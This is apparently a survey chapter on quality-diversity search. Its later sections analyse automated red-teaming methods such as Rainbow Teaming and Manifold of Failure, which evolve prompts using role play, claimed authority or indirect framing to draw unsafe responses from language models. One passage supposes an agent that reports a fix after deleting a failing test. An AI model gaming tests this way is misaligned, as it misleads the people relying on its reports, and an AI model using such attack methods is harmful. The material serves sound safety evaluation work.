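Suppose the threshold for entering the archive is 1, and a new item is 0.8 away from its nearest neighbour in the archive. If its mean distance to the useful items is 2, then $r$ is 0.5, the stretched distance is 0.4, and the item is too similar to enter. If that mean distance is 0.5 instead, then $r$ is 2, the stretched distance is 1.6, and the item enters.

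On the navigation task, RUDA's archives needed fewer moves than AURORA's. On a task that rewarded walking forward, RUDA's archives covered a smaller range of gaits overall, but a larger range among robots that had walked at least 1.4 metres. An evaluator would want this trade-off only if the task is known. Someone looking for unexpected failures of a language model may not want to fill the archive with variations on failures that have already proved useful.

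### Features learned from judgements of similarity

People who can't list the features that matter to them can often still say which of two things is more like a third. In 2023, two groups independently proposed learning descriptors from such answers.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, call their method DivHF. It shows a person three items and asks which two are most similar and which two are most different. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, use a simpler question: is $x_2$ or $x_3$ more like $x_1$? Both methods train a network to turn items into short lists of numbers whose distances agree with the answers. If a person says that $x_1$ is more like $x_2$, and the three items have descriptors $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, the method of Ding and colleagues reduces the penalty

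$$\max\big(0,\; m + D(z_1, z_2) - D(z_1, z_3)\big)$$

where $D$ is distance and $m$ is a margin. If $m$ is 0.5 and the two distances are 0.8 and 1.2, the order is right but the gap is too small, so a penalty of 0.1 remains. Training pushes $z_3$ away or pulls $z_2$ closer until the gap reaches 0.5.

Early in a search, most items are poor, and judgements about poor items may not help tell good ones apart. Ding and colleagues therefore collect new judgements as the archive improves, and retrain the descriptor on them.

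In both groups' robot experiments, a program answered the questions instead of a person, by comparing the robots' true positions or foot contacts. This made it possible to measure how well each method recovers a known descriptor, but the answers were free of the mistakes and disagreements that people would introduce.

Ding and colleagues tested the methods on a robot arm and a maze, using final position as the true descriptor. The table shows the share of final-position cells each method filled, counting first everything it found during the search and then only what remained in its archive at the end.

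| Descriptor used in the search | Arm: found | Arm: kept | Maze: found | Maze: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA (best of four versions in each column) | 63.2% | 20.3% | 46.7% | 23.7% |
| Learned from similarity judgements | 77.3% | 59.9% | 51.3% | 27.2% |
| True position | 79.5% | 79.5% | 52.7% | 52.6% |

The descriptor learned from judgements guided the search almost as well as the true one. But the archive kept much less of what the search had found, because the learned descriptor put robots with different final positions in the same cell. In the maze, this lost about half of the coverage. The "kept" columns are the relevant ones for anyone who uses the final archive as a map of behaviour. Logging everything the search evaluated would make it possible to sort the items again later with a better descriptor.

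Wang and colleagues tested DivHF on four simulated walking robots with 25,000 sets of three, using foot contact as the true descriptor. They counted an answer as correct only if the learned descriptor identified both the most similar and the most different pair. Random guessing would do this one time in six. DivHF was right 72% of the time on the best robot and 31% on the worst. An autoencoder trained without judgements was right 17% to 37% of the time, so on one robot it did no better than guessing.

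More accurate descriptors did not always lead to better archives. On the HalfCheetah robot, a basic version of DivHF was right 35% of the time and the full version 56%, but the basic version's QD-score was 60% higher. On average across the four robots, searching with the true descriptor gave a QD-score about 2.5 times DivHF's. Wang and colleagues also report that DivHF usually outperformed Ding and colleagues' method. However, they used only the penalty formula from that method and collected all judgements in advance, so they did not test its repeated retraining.

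When Ding and colleagues generated pictures with Stable Diffusion, an image model, they took similarity judgements from DreamSim, a model that other researchers had trained on real human judgements. The average distance between pictures in a set was 0.517 with their method, compared with 0.405 for a simpler method that generated the same number of pictures and kept those that best matched the prompt. However, DreamSim both guided the search and measured these distances, so a blind study with 50 human evaluations provides better evidence. People found the new method's pictures more varied in 67% of cases and the simpler method's in 25%. They preferred the new method's pictures in 58% of cases and the simpler method's in 32%.

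Collecting 25,000 judgements from people, at ten seconds each, would take about 70 hours. Wang and colleagues list the number of questions as a limitation, and leave open what to do when people disagree about which items are alike.

### Categories assigned by a language model

A judge model can replace both the hand-coded formula and the people. The evaluator writes a question in ordinary language, and the judge model's answer for each text determines which cell the text goes in. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) introduced this approach for creative writing. In that work, a language model also wrote the new texts, using texts from the archive as examples, and the judge scored their quality.

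In one set of experiments, the texts were opinions about eating vegetables or short stories about a spy and a politician. The judge answered "positive" or "negative" for an opinion, "romance" or "horror" for a story's genre, and "happy" or "tragic" for its ending. The descriptor measured how much more probable one answer was than the other, and the researchers divided its range into 20 intervals. They made the intervals narrower towards the extremes because intervals of equal width did not match what readers would notice.

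Each search was run five times, for 2,000 rounds each time. The search method achieved significantly higher QD-scores than four simpler methods, including one that searched only for quality and one that sampled repeatedly from a prompt with three fixed examples. But the judge that guided the search also calculated these scores, so six people read a sample of the texts. They gave 280 ratings in all, each consisting of a quality score from 1 to 5 and a choice of three categories, such as romance, horror or neither.

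For these simple distinctions, the judge was about as reliable as another person. It chose the same category as a human reader 73% of the time, as often as two human readers agreed. When two readers agreed, the judge chose their category 82% of the time, or 95% of the time if that category was not the neutral one.

The search had much less of an advantage when people rated the texts. The researchers calculated a version of the QD-score from the readers' categories and quality scores, and the search and the fixed prompt practically tied, at 0.772 and 0.767. Readers gave the fixed prompt's texts slightly higher quality scores (4.1 against 3.9). Among the texts that the judge rated highest, its scores no longer correlated with human ratings. A search that keeps only top-scoring texts will therefore tend to collect texts that the judge overrates.

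The researchers also replaced the judge with embeddings, placing each opinion by comparing its embedding with those of sentences such as "This is a positive opinion". In all four matched comparisons, readers gave higher quality scores to the texts from the judge-guided search. The embedding-guided search had drifted towards texts that closely resembled the sentence describing the topic. These comparisons are weak evidence about descriptors because the embeddings replaced the judge's quality score as well as its categories. The judge agreed with readers about categories only slightly more often than the embeddings did, and each search contributed only five texts.

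Another experiment used GPT-4 to write and judge poems in a grid of five genres and five tones. Asking for rewrites of poems already in the archive gave a QD-score of 130, against 76 for asking for 200 poems, but it left some cells empty, including limericks. Telling the model which genre and tone to aim for in each rewrite worked better, but only matched asking for a new poem of a random genre and tone each time. When an evaluator can name the cells and the model can follow the instruction, asking for each kind of output directly may work as well as searching for it.

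A judge model applies only the distinctions in its question. When the descriptor was "romance or horror", nothing pushed the search to vary whether a story was in the first or third person. When the descriptor was whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted. The researchers suggest asking a language model to propose further distinctions. This would provide more options, but someone would still have to choose among them.

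### When the descriptor is tied to quality

*Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and colleagues, 2015) showed that the relation between descriptor and quality affects how well different search algorithms perform. In Lehman and Stanley's maze, the two are closely related because a robot's final position (the descriptor) determines its distance from the goal (the quality).

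A close relation between the descriptor and the quality score makes the search easier but the archive less informative. Suppose someone uses the amount of money saved both to sort heating advice and to score it. The archive will contain one suggestion that saves £300, one that saves £200, and so on down to one that saves nothing. The evaluator learns that worse advice exists, but not whether there are several good ways to save £300. Using severity as both descriptor and quality score in a search for a model's failures would cause the same problem.

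With a descriptor unrelated to quality, such as the body shape of the virtual creatures, every cell could hold a good item, so the archive can show how many kinds of item do well. But filling cells no longer leads the search towards quality. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Searching For Quality Diversity When Diversity Is Unaligned With Quality*, looked at using several descriptors at once. For example, in a maze, final position could lead the search towards the goal while another descriptor recorded the robots' different ways of moving. The same idea could work for prompts, with one descriptor for progress towards a failure and another for the kind of failure.

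### The cost of more dimensions

Adding more features to a descriptor seems like an easy way to avoid missing something. But with $k$ intervals on each of $d$ axes, a grid has $k^d$ cells, so ten intervals on each of six axes give

$$10^6 = 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ cells}$$

A search with 2,000 evaluations, like those for the opinions and stories, could fill at most 0.2% of the cells. Coverage would be tiny whatever the model did, and most items would be alone in their cells, so the search would rarely compare them on quality.

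One remedy is to fix the number of cells in advance. The algorithm spreads, say, 10,000 centre points through the descriptor space and assigns each item to the nearest one. This saves memory but makes each cell very wide when the descriptor has many dimensions. In two dimensions, 10,000 equal square cells each span 1% of each axis. In ten dimensions, each cell would have to span about 40% of every axis, since $10{,}000^{-1/10} \approx 0.4$. The problem is worse if the descriptor is a whole picture. Grillotti and Cully point out that the pictures a robot's camera can take are a tiny part of all possible pictures, so nearly all the centre points lie where no item can go and the real items fall into a few cells.

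Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces*, call this kind of crowding, where many different items have nearly the same descriptor, "distortion". It can happen in two dimensions, but more dimensions make it worse. They demonstrated it with CMA-MAE, a leading search algorithm, on test problems with two and ten descriptor dimensions and 10,000 cells each. The algorithm produced 540 items per round, but in the ten-dimensional problem, the items in a round eventually fell into only about 30 cells.

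CMA-MAE stalls in such cases because of how it decides where to search next. It gives each new item $\theta$ an improvement value

$$\Delta(\theta) = f(\theta) - f_A(m(\theta))$$

where $f$ is the quality score, $m(\theta)$ is the descriptor, and $f_A$ is a discount that grows as the search finds good items in that part of the space. The algorithm then produces more items in the direction of the highest improvement values. For example, suppose two new items both have a quality of 5, and one lies closer to an unexplored region. CMA-MAE stores a single discount for each cell. If both items are in a cell with a discount of 3, both get an improvement value of 2, and the algorithm can't tell which direction is more promising.

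Discount Model Search replaces the stored values with a neural network that computes a discount from a descriptor. The network's output changes smoothly across the space, so the item nearer the unexplored region might get a discount of 2.8 instead of 3, and so a slightly higher improvement value. To keep discounts low in unexplored regions, each round of training also includes the centres of some empty cells, with the lowest possible quality as the target.

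Tjanaka and colleagues report that their method outperformed CMA-MAE and other algorithms, both on high-dimensional test problems and on two tasks that use pictures as descriptors. In one of these tasks, the user supplied landscape photographs instead of a list of features, and the search found a picture of a hiker's face to suit each landscape, such as a hiker in a thick jacket for the mountains. Giving examples may be easier than naming features when the differences are hard to describe.

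A smoother discount can't recover information that the descriptor has lost, so the network gives two items with the same descriptor the same discount, however different they are in other ways. The method also needs each item to be a list of numbers that it can adjust gradually, so a search that has a language model rewrite prompts would need a different way to use the improvement values. And since the archive still keeps one item per cell, the final map doesn't show the variety within large cells. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, see the division into separate regions as a difficulty in itself.

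### Choices that remain with the user

Whatever a descriptor's source, the user has to decide what it describes. In a search over prompts, it could describe the prompt, the response or the whole episode. A grid of prompt topics can fill up completely even if the target model gives the same refusal to every prompt, so it shows the range of the prompts rather than the range of the model's behaviour. A descriptor of the response avoids this problem but may miss how the model arrived at the response. For example, two agents may both report that they have fixed a program when one of them did it by deleting the test that the program had failed. If their final messages are identical, only a descriptor of the whole episode will distinguish them.

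The user also has to choose how finely to divide the space. In the story experiments, the judge's scale had 20 intervals, but two people sorting the texts into three categories disagreed about a quarter of the time. Readers may not notice any difference between texts in neighbouring intervals, and counting those intervals as separate kinds then inflates the measured variety. Very broad categories can hide repetition, since a hundred "horror" stories could all have the same plot. To check the divisions, the user can show people pairs of items from neighbouring cells and ask whether the items differ in a way that matters for the user's purpose.

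Someone also has to decide what matters, even when the method looks automatic. With AURORA, it is partly the person who chooses what the sensors record. With similarity judgements, it is the people who answer and whoever selects the items they see. With a judge model, it is the person who writes the question, though the result also depends on what the judge learned in training about words like "romance". A novelist might want stories sorted by narrator, while a safety tester might only care whether a story contains working instructions for a weapon. Agreement with a few readers doesn't show which distinctions other people need. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, the readers were co-authors and selected colleagues, who chose from categories fixed in advance.

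## Searching a fixed grid for a model's failures

Researchers search for a language model's failures by filling the archive with prompts and using the severity of the target model's response as each prompt's quality score. Many automated methods of *red teaming*, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, look for an attack that works on one chosen request. A filled archive should also show how many kinds of prompt lead to harmful responses.

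### Rainbow Teaming and its assigned categories

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) used a 100-cell grid that crossed ten risk categories, such as self-harm, with ten styles of attack, such as role play. Each search ran for 2,000 iterations.

1. The search picks a random prompt from the archive as the parent, and picks a cell for the new prompt, favouring cells whose current prompt is weak.
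2. A language model called the *mutator* rewrites the parent twice, once to fit the cell's risk category and once to fit its attack style. The search drops the result if it shares too much wording with the parent.
3. The target model responds to the new prompt.
4. A judge model compares this response with the response to the cell's current prompt and decides which is more unsafe. It votes several times, with the order of the two swapped, and the new prompt takes the cell if it wins the majority.

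Comparing responses in pairs avoids a problem with fixed scales, where a prompt that has reached the top score can never lose its place.

Unlike ordinary MAP-Elites, Rainbow Teaming chooses a cell before writing the prompt and never checks which cell the finished prompt belongs in. Samvelyan and colleagues argue that this avoids classifier errors, keeps the mutator from leaving out whole categories and saves effort on cells that already hold strong prompts. But a filled cell shows only that the mutator was told to write that kind of prompt. If it was told to use role play and didn't, the prompt would still count as role play.

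The evaluation partly checks the risk labels but not the attack-style labels. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, counted an attack as successful only if the response violated the risk category of the prompt's cell. Of 300 prompts tested on Llama 2-chat 7B, it counted 95% as successful. GPT-4, which judged only whether the response was unsafe in general, counted 92%. The risk labels therefore seem to fit the responses fairly well.

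The full search had a higher success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B than two simplified versions designed to test whether the archive helps. One version wrote each new prompt from scratch, without the archive, and the other rewrote prompts only within their own cells. This result supports the idea that rewriting a prompt of one kind can lead to a successful prompt of another kind.

### What the success rates measure

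After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the archive drew unsafe responses from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, as judged by GPT-4. The figure was 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. The search selected prompts for drawing unsafe responses, so these percentages don't measure how often the models respond unsafely in ordinary use.

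The automatic classifiers agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. On 100 pairs of prompts and responses, human raters agreed with one another 83% of the time, with GPT-4 81% of the time and with Llama Guard 78% of the time. Agreement was worse in a version of the search that looked for prompts that got models to help with cyberattacks. An automatic test counted every prompt in the archives for four models as a success, while human experts counted between 80% and 94% of them.

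A full grid can also contain many similar prompts. When Samvelyan and colleagues turned off the filter that drops prompts resembling their parents, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU, which measures how much wording the prompts in a set share, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had reused its most effective prompts in many cells. Someone who counted only successful cells would have preferred this archive, although it contained fewer distinct prompts.

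Samvelyan and colleagues also trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the prompts from 12 archives. Its failure rate on prompts from three other archives fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the retrained model still reached 39%. A developer who reruns an old archive on a new version of a model may therefore greatly underestimate how many failures a new search would find.

### Several prompts per cell

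*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) kept every prompt whose severity score exceeded 0.6, instead of one per grid cell. The score was the probability that a judge model assigned to the word "unsafe". With Ministral 8B as the target, the final archive held 10,418 prompts on average, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming.

Keeping more than the highest-scoring prompt in each cell gives some idea of the spread within cells. In searches that started from one set of harmful questions, 87% of all stored prompts worked on Ministral 8B. The figure was 92% for the median-scoring prompt in each cell and 96% for the highest-scoring one, and an archive of elites alone would have given only the 96%. Even the 87% is not typical of a cell, because the archive excluded prompts that scored 0.6 or less.

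The comparison with Rainbow Teaming, which reached only 54% in the same searches, is less informative. Dang and colleagues gave both methods 1,000 iterations, but RainbowPlus generated 20 candidates in each iteration, while Rainbow Teaming as originally described generates one. They also used a model with three billion parameters to write prompts, whereas Samvelyan and colleagues used one with 70 billion. On Llama 3.1 8B, this version of Rainbow Teaming succeeded 36% to 47% of the time, about half the rate that Samvelyan and colleagues reported for Llama 3 8B. The judges and the number of iterations differed too, so the prompt writer may not explain the whole gap, but a success rate clearly depends on the whole search set-up as well as the target model.

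Dang and colleagues report that diversity stayed about the same, at 0.84 for both methods on Ministral 8B. They calculated this score from one prompt per cell in both archives, so the score doesn't show how varied the other ten thousand prompts were. Those prompts could be new kinds of attack or slight rewordings of the first hundred. Dang and colleagues also list having to choose the axes by hand as a limitation.

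### A finer grid and three target models

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) replaces the named categories with two scales. One runs from a direct request to a wholly metaphorical or hypothetical one, and the other from no claim of authority to a strong one. After the search writes a prompt, a language model places it on both scales. Each scale has 25 intervals, so the grid has 625 cells.

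Two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each response from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm. The highest of the ten scores was the response's severity, and a cell counted as a failure if its severity exceeded 0.5. Each search was limited to 15,000 queries.

| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled cells | 394 | 227 | 452 |
| Coverage | 63.0% | 36.3% | 72.3% |
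| Cells above 0.5 | 370 | 146 | 0 |
| Highest severity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Mean severity of filled cells | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| QD-score | 366.9 | 165.8 | 213.2 |

The QD-score equals the number of filled cells times their mean severity. For GPT-OSS-20B, this is

$$227 \times 0.73 \approx 166$$

and for GPT-5-Mini it is 452 × 0.472, or about 213. Munshi and colleagues write that GPT-5-Mini had the lowest QD-score, but their table gives that place to GPT-OSS-20B. It is an easy mistake to make, because one would expect the model with no failures to have the lowest score. GPT-5-Mini scored higher because the search filled twice as many cells, all with responses below or at the failure threshold. A QD-score on its own can therefore rank two models in the wrong order for safety.

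Munshi and colleagues compared their search with four other methods on the same budget. PAIR has one model repeatedly rewrite a prompt based on the target's replies, and TAP explores several such rewrites as branches of a tree. GCG adjusts a string of characters at the end of the prompt, and the fourth method draws prompts at random. Their own search found the most failing cells on the only two models that failed. On Llama-3-8B it found 370, against 291 for PAIR and 255 for TAP. On GPT-OSS-20B it found 146, against 73 for PAIR and 68 for TAP.

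On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR covered more of the grid than the MAP-Elites search, filling 63.2% of the cells compared with 36.3%. Munshi and colleagues respond that 64% of the cells their search filled were failures, compared with 18.5% of PAIR's. But a method can raise that percentage by leaving safe cells empty. Random prompts filled only five cells on this model, and three of them (60%) were failures. The counts of failing cells, 146 for MAP-Elites and 73 for PAIR, are better evidence that MAP-Elites found more failures.

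The same percentage also makes defences look weaker than they were. When a system rewrote prompts according to a set of principles before Llama-3-8B received them, the share of filled cells that failed barely changed, from 93.9% to 91.5%. But coverage fell from 63.0% to 18.7%, so the number of failing cells dropped from 370 to about 107. Most of the failing cells were gone, though some regions of failure persisted, as Munshi and colleagues emphasise.

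Some of the other figures need caution. GCG reportedly filled 7.2% of the grid (45 cells) on Llama-3-8B but found failures in 173 cells, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. In smaller searches on five other models, with three runs each, results varied a lot between runs. Coverage for Llama 4 Maverick, for example, averaged 24.3% with a standard deviation of 15.0 percentage points. The table for the three main models doesn't show variation between runs, so small differences between those models may be due to chance.

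### Varied prompts and varied responses

Both axes of this grid describe the prompt, so coverage measures how much of the grid the search filled with prompts, not how varied the responses were. GPT-5-Mini had the highest coverage and no failing cells, but it could have given nearly the same refusal to all 452 prompts.

The map of Llama-3-8B has the same limit. Its 370 failing cells show that many combinations of indirectness and claimed authority can lead to a harmful response, but not how many kinds of harm those responses involve. If the prompts were different ways of asking for the same thing, for example, the responses could all fall into one of the ten harm categories.

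The judges had already scored every response in all ten categories, but the search used only the highest score. Recording that score's category as a descriptor of the response would have required no further judging and would have shown whether the failures were of one kind or many. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* built its archive from the texts a model wrote rather than from requests. Rainbow Teaming falls between the two, because its grid describes requests but Llama Guard checked whether the harm in the response matched the request's category.

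If the axes describe only prompts, the large differences in coverage between target models need an explanation. One likely reason is the "empty-cell quality threshold" of 0.05 that Munshi and colleagues list among their settings. If the search did not fill an empty cell with a prompt that scored below 0.05, a completely safe response would leave the cell empty. For GPT-OSS-20B, 398 cells were empty, and Munshi and colleagues suggest that their methods of rewriting prompts had difficulty filling much of the grid. But PAIR filled 395 cells on the same model, so prompts for many of the empty cells must have been possible. The search may have tried prompts for some of these cells and received safe responses.

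On all three maps, severity changes abruptly at certain levels of claimed authority. Munshi and colleagues infer that the target models recognise authority in discrete steps. More simply, the model that placed the prompts on the grid may have favoured round numbers, as language models tend to do when asked for a score. Each row is 0.04 wide, so if this scorer used only multiples of 0.05, no prompt could land in the rows starting at 0.16, 0.36, 0.56 and 0.76. The narrow bands of low severity on the Llama-3-8B map are at about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80, close to three of these rows. This explanation is only an inference, and the scorer must sometimes have given other values, because GPT-5-Mini's map has 452 filled cells and multiples of 0.05 could reach only 441. A histogram of the scorer's raw scores would show whether the bands are real.

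### An identical ceiling under every method

Random prompts, TAP, PAIR and MAP-Elites all reached the same maximum severity for GPT-5-Mini, 0.50. Munshi and colleagues take this as a sign of strong safety training. But four such different methods would be unlikely to reach exactly the same maximum by chance, so the scoring is worth checking.

Each judge gave a verdict of safe or unsafe and a confidence score, and the list of settings includes a weight of 0.5 between votes and probabilities. The severity formula may therefore have looked like this:

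$$s = 0.5\,v + 0.5\,c$$

where $v$ is the share of judges that voted "unsafe" and $c$ is their average confidence score. If both judges vote "safe", $v$ is 0 and severity cannot exceed 0.5. The ceiling would then mean only that no response from GPT-5-Mini got an "unsafe" vote in the category that determined its score.

A score of exactly 0.50 requires $c$ to be 1, which would be strange if $c$ were the probability of harm in a response that both judges considered safe. If $c$ were instead each judge's confidence in its own verdict, a plain refusal would score close to 0.50. The search would then have been collecting the responses that the judges were most certain were harmless, and a mean severity of 0.47 would not indicate moderate harm.

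The results on GPT-OSS-20B give some support for a scoring effect. GCG filled 217 cells on that model and also peaked at exactly 0.50, although every other method reached at least 0.97. But some cells for GPT-OSS-20B scored close to 0, which is hard to explain if every confident refusal scores near 0.50. Publishing the votes and confidence scores separately would settle the question. The finding that no cell exceeded the threshold holds either way, as far as the two judges can be trusted.

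### Groups that form during the search

A fixed grid has no cell for a kind of failure that nobody thought of. One remedy is to have a model invent the tests, as Automated Capability Discovery does. Another is to let the groups form as prompts accumulate. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) takes the second approach with ToxSearch-S, which looks for prompts that make a model produce toxic text. Google's Perspective API, a classifier for abusive language, scores the text for toxicity.

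Each group's leader is its most successful prompt. A new prompt joins the group with the nearest leader if the distance between them is below 0.25. Otherwise it goes into a reserve pool, where enough similar prompts can later form a new group. Two groups merge if their leaders are too close, and a group that stops improving no longer supplies parents for new prompts.

The first experiment compared ToxSearch-S with ToxSearch, an earlier version without groups, in five runs of 50 generations each. Peak toxicity was about 0.73 with groups and 0.47 without. The runs produced 12 to 28 groups, and prompts in different groups were on average 1.93 times as far apart as prompts in the same group. Some separation is inevitable because the method groups prompts by how close they are.

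The advantage in peak toxicity disappeared in a larger comparison. In *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) ran ToxSearch, ToxSearch-S and RainbowPlus seven times each, with about 1,000 evaluations per run. Median peak toxicity was lowest for ToxSearch-S and highest for RainbowPlus, but the differences were not statistically significant.

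Two measures of diversity ranked ToxSearch-S and RainbowPlus in opposite orders. Among the 50 most toxic prompts of each run, RainbowPlus had a higher average distance between prompts, while ToxSearch-S had more clusters. A cluster required at least three prompts close together, so 50 unrelated prompts would have had the highest average distance but no clusters. The higher cluster count for ToxSearch-S may therefore partly reflect repetition.

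Unlike the grids, ToxSearch-S takes the responses into account when it sorts prompts. The distance between two items is

$$d = 0.7\, d_{\text{prompt}} + 0.3\, d_{\text{response}}$$

where $d_{\text{prompt}}$ compares the embeddings of the prompts and $d_{\text{response}}$ compares eight scores that the Perspective API gave the responses. In practice the responses hardly mattered. Among the 100 starting prompts, the median prompt distance was 0.434 and the median response distance was 0.022. With these values, the prompts contribute 0.304 to the total and the responses only 0.007, or about 2%.

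The weights still had a large effect on the number of groups. With all the weight on the prompts, the starting set formed no groups. It formed seven with the chosen weights, ten with 40% of the weight on the responses, and five with 50%. Shelar and Desell say the response term helps separate near-duplicate prompts. But response distances are so small that giving them more weight also shrinks the total distance, while the threshold stays at 0.25. The share of pairs close enough to join rose from 0.6% to 7.9% at the chosen weights, and to 79.7% with equal weights. Most of the change in the number of groups probably comes from this shrinkage, which has the same effect as loosening the threshold.

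In the follow-up paper *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) sorted the same 3,139 prompts in four ways, using the same distance threshold each time. They measured distance with either embeddings or a classifier that estimates whether two prompts imply each other, and they grouped prompts either around a leader or through chains of neighbours. Chaining can put two unlike prompts in the same group if a series of similar prompts connects them.

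| Distance measure | Groups around leaders | Groups through chains |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 356 | 167 |
| Mutual implication | 463 | 10 |

With mutual implication and chains, one group contained 96% of the grouped prompts, and 81% of them were off topic for their group. With embeddings and chains, only 1.7% of the grouped prompts were off topic.

Shelar and Desell then ran ten complete searches with each combination, using 2,000 evaluations per search. Searches with mutual implication and chains ended with a median of two groups, while those with embeddings and chains ended with a median of 55. Yet the median score of the 50 most severe prompts was 0.80 for both. The combination that produced the most groups, 89, scored 0.69, though the runs varied too much to establish a reliable ranking. Having more groups also did not consistently make the top 50 prompts more varied.

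The searches differed more clearly in the topics they covered. In the highest band of severity, the search with embeddings and chains had 21 groups covering 20 topics. The search with mutual implication and chains had 70 ungrouped prompts on seven topics, and almost half of those prompts traced back to the topic of a single starting prompt. Both distance measures compare only the prompts. Shelar and Desell caution that a large distance under mutual implication does not show that two prompts produce different behaviour in the target model.

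## Letting one model invent tests for another

An archive of tests does not need preset axes. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one language model, the *scientist*, invent tests for another, the *subject*. The same model can play both roles. A new test joined the archive if a model judged it interestingly different from the most similar tests already there.

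Automated Capability Discovery (ACD) is closer to novelty search than to MAP-Elites, because its archive has no cells and a new item never replaces an old one. ACD shows a new item's nearest neighbours to a model, which decides whether the item is new enough, whereas novelty search calculates a score from those neighbours.

### From a proposal to an archive entry

Each item in the archive is a *task family*, a short Python program in a format adapted from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It contains two related tasks, along with instructions for the subject and a function that scores an answer as 1 or 0. In one starter family, the subject must repeat "Hello, world!" or "Greetings, universe!", and the function checks for an exact match. If a task has no single right answer, such as writing a short story, the function can call GPT-4o as a judge.

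1. **Propose.** The scientist sees the code of an earlier family and summaries of others, and writes a new family that might reveal a surprising ability or failure.
2. **Revise.** The scientist sees how the subject did on the draft, and has up to five rounds to fix errors or change the difficulty.
3. **Filter.** A program compares embeddings to find the five most similar families in the archive. GPT-4o then decides whether the new family is "interestingly new", considering its subject area, its difficulty, the ability it tests and whether the subject succeeded.
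4. **Test.** The subject attempts the task five times, reasoning step by step before each answer.
5. **Record.** The archive stores the family as a success if at least 60% of the attempts succeed, and otherwise as a failure.

Lu and colleagues describe the entries as things the subject consistently does or consistently fails to do, but three successes out of five is a loose standard. If the subject succeeds on each attempt with probability $p$, the chance of a recorded success is

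$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

For $p = 0.4$ this is about 0.32, so almost a third of the tasks that the subject gets right only 40% of the time would enter the archive as abilities.

### GPT-4o as its own examiner

In the main run, GPT-4o was the scientist, the subject, the novelty checker and the judge. It proposed 5,000 task families and kept 1,330. The run cost $450, or about 34 cents for each one kept. A clustering algorithm then sorted the families into 25 groups. GPT-4o succeeded on all 41 families about legal texts, but on only 55% of the 31 about advanced mathematics. Newer models have since superseded GPT-4o and the other models in the study, so these success rates are of historical interest.

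To check the results, Lu and colleagues surveyed paid online workers who had used language models before. The workers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also judged whether GPT-4o's answers were correct, and their verdicts agreed with the automatic scores with an F1 of 0.86. This measure combines precision $P$, the share of automatically accepted answers that people also accepted, with recall $R$, the share of answers accepted by people that the automatic scoring also accepted:

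$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

An F1 of 0.86 is weak evidence that the scoring can recognise failures. A judge that accepted every answer would have a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of answers that people accepted. If that share were 75%, its F1 would also be 0.86. GPT-4o's recorded success rate was about 88%, so most of the answers were probably correct.

The automatic judge and people agreed least on tasks that people rated very difficult. As difficulty rose, people accepted far fewer answers, while the automatic success rate hardly changed. The judge may be too lenient on hard tasks, but the workers had at most two minutes per task and may have made mistakes. Either way, an expert needs to check any recorded success on a hard task.

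Some individual entries have other problems. Lu and colleagues picked their highlights by hand, because the workers called 37% of the results surprising and a model's choices did not match their own. They describe one highlight, a logic puzzle, as a new variant with 17 clues that they could not find online. But the version in their appendix has 15 clues and is almost word for word the "zebra puzzle" that a magazine published in 1962, so GPT-4o may have remembered the answer.

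Another highlight, from a run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist, is a task that GPT-4o failed. The instructions asked for a cipher made of colour words, but GPT-4o used animal names. This may be a logging error rather than GPT-4o's mistake, since every family contains two tasks and the records may have paired one task's instructions with the other's reply. GPT-4o's encoding was otherwise flawless, and two other replies from the same run also seem to answer a different prompt. In one, the prompt concerns the invented language Lojban, but the reply discusses Ithkuil, another invented language.

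### Whose range the archive shows

Lu and colleagues ran the search with three pairs of models, for 5,000 generations each.

| Scientist | Subject | Families kept | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

Replacing the subject with a much weaker model changed the number of families by 5% and left the broad categories similar. Keeping the subject and replacing the scientist more than doubled the number of families. The size and topics of the archive therefore depend more on the scientist than on the subject.

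Nine of the 46 clusters in Claude's archive have "quantum" in their names, including quantum-inspired music and quantum-inspired storytelling. These nine clusters hold 633 families. GPT-4o, which checked novelty in every run, accepted 57% of Claude's proposals but only 27% of its own. Combining unrelated subjects may be an easy way to pass the novelty check, since almost any new pair will differ from its neighbours. Similarly, in Lehman and Stanley's maze without outer walls, robots could always find a new stopping place without getting better at solving mazes.

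The choice of subject has more effect on the pattern of successes and failures. When Lu and colleagues gave the 1,330 families from the first run to Llama 3 8B, it did much worse than GPT-4o on tasks that required several steps of reasoning. The gap was narrower in creative writing, perhaps partly because a lenient judge scored much of it. The scientist had also adjusted the tasks' difficulty to GPT-4o, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. In the separate search designed around Llama 3 8B, the model succeeded on only 28% of the puzzle families, and one puzzle sent it into an endless loop.

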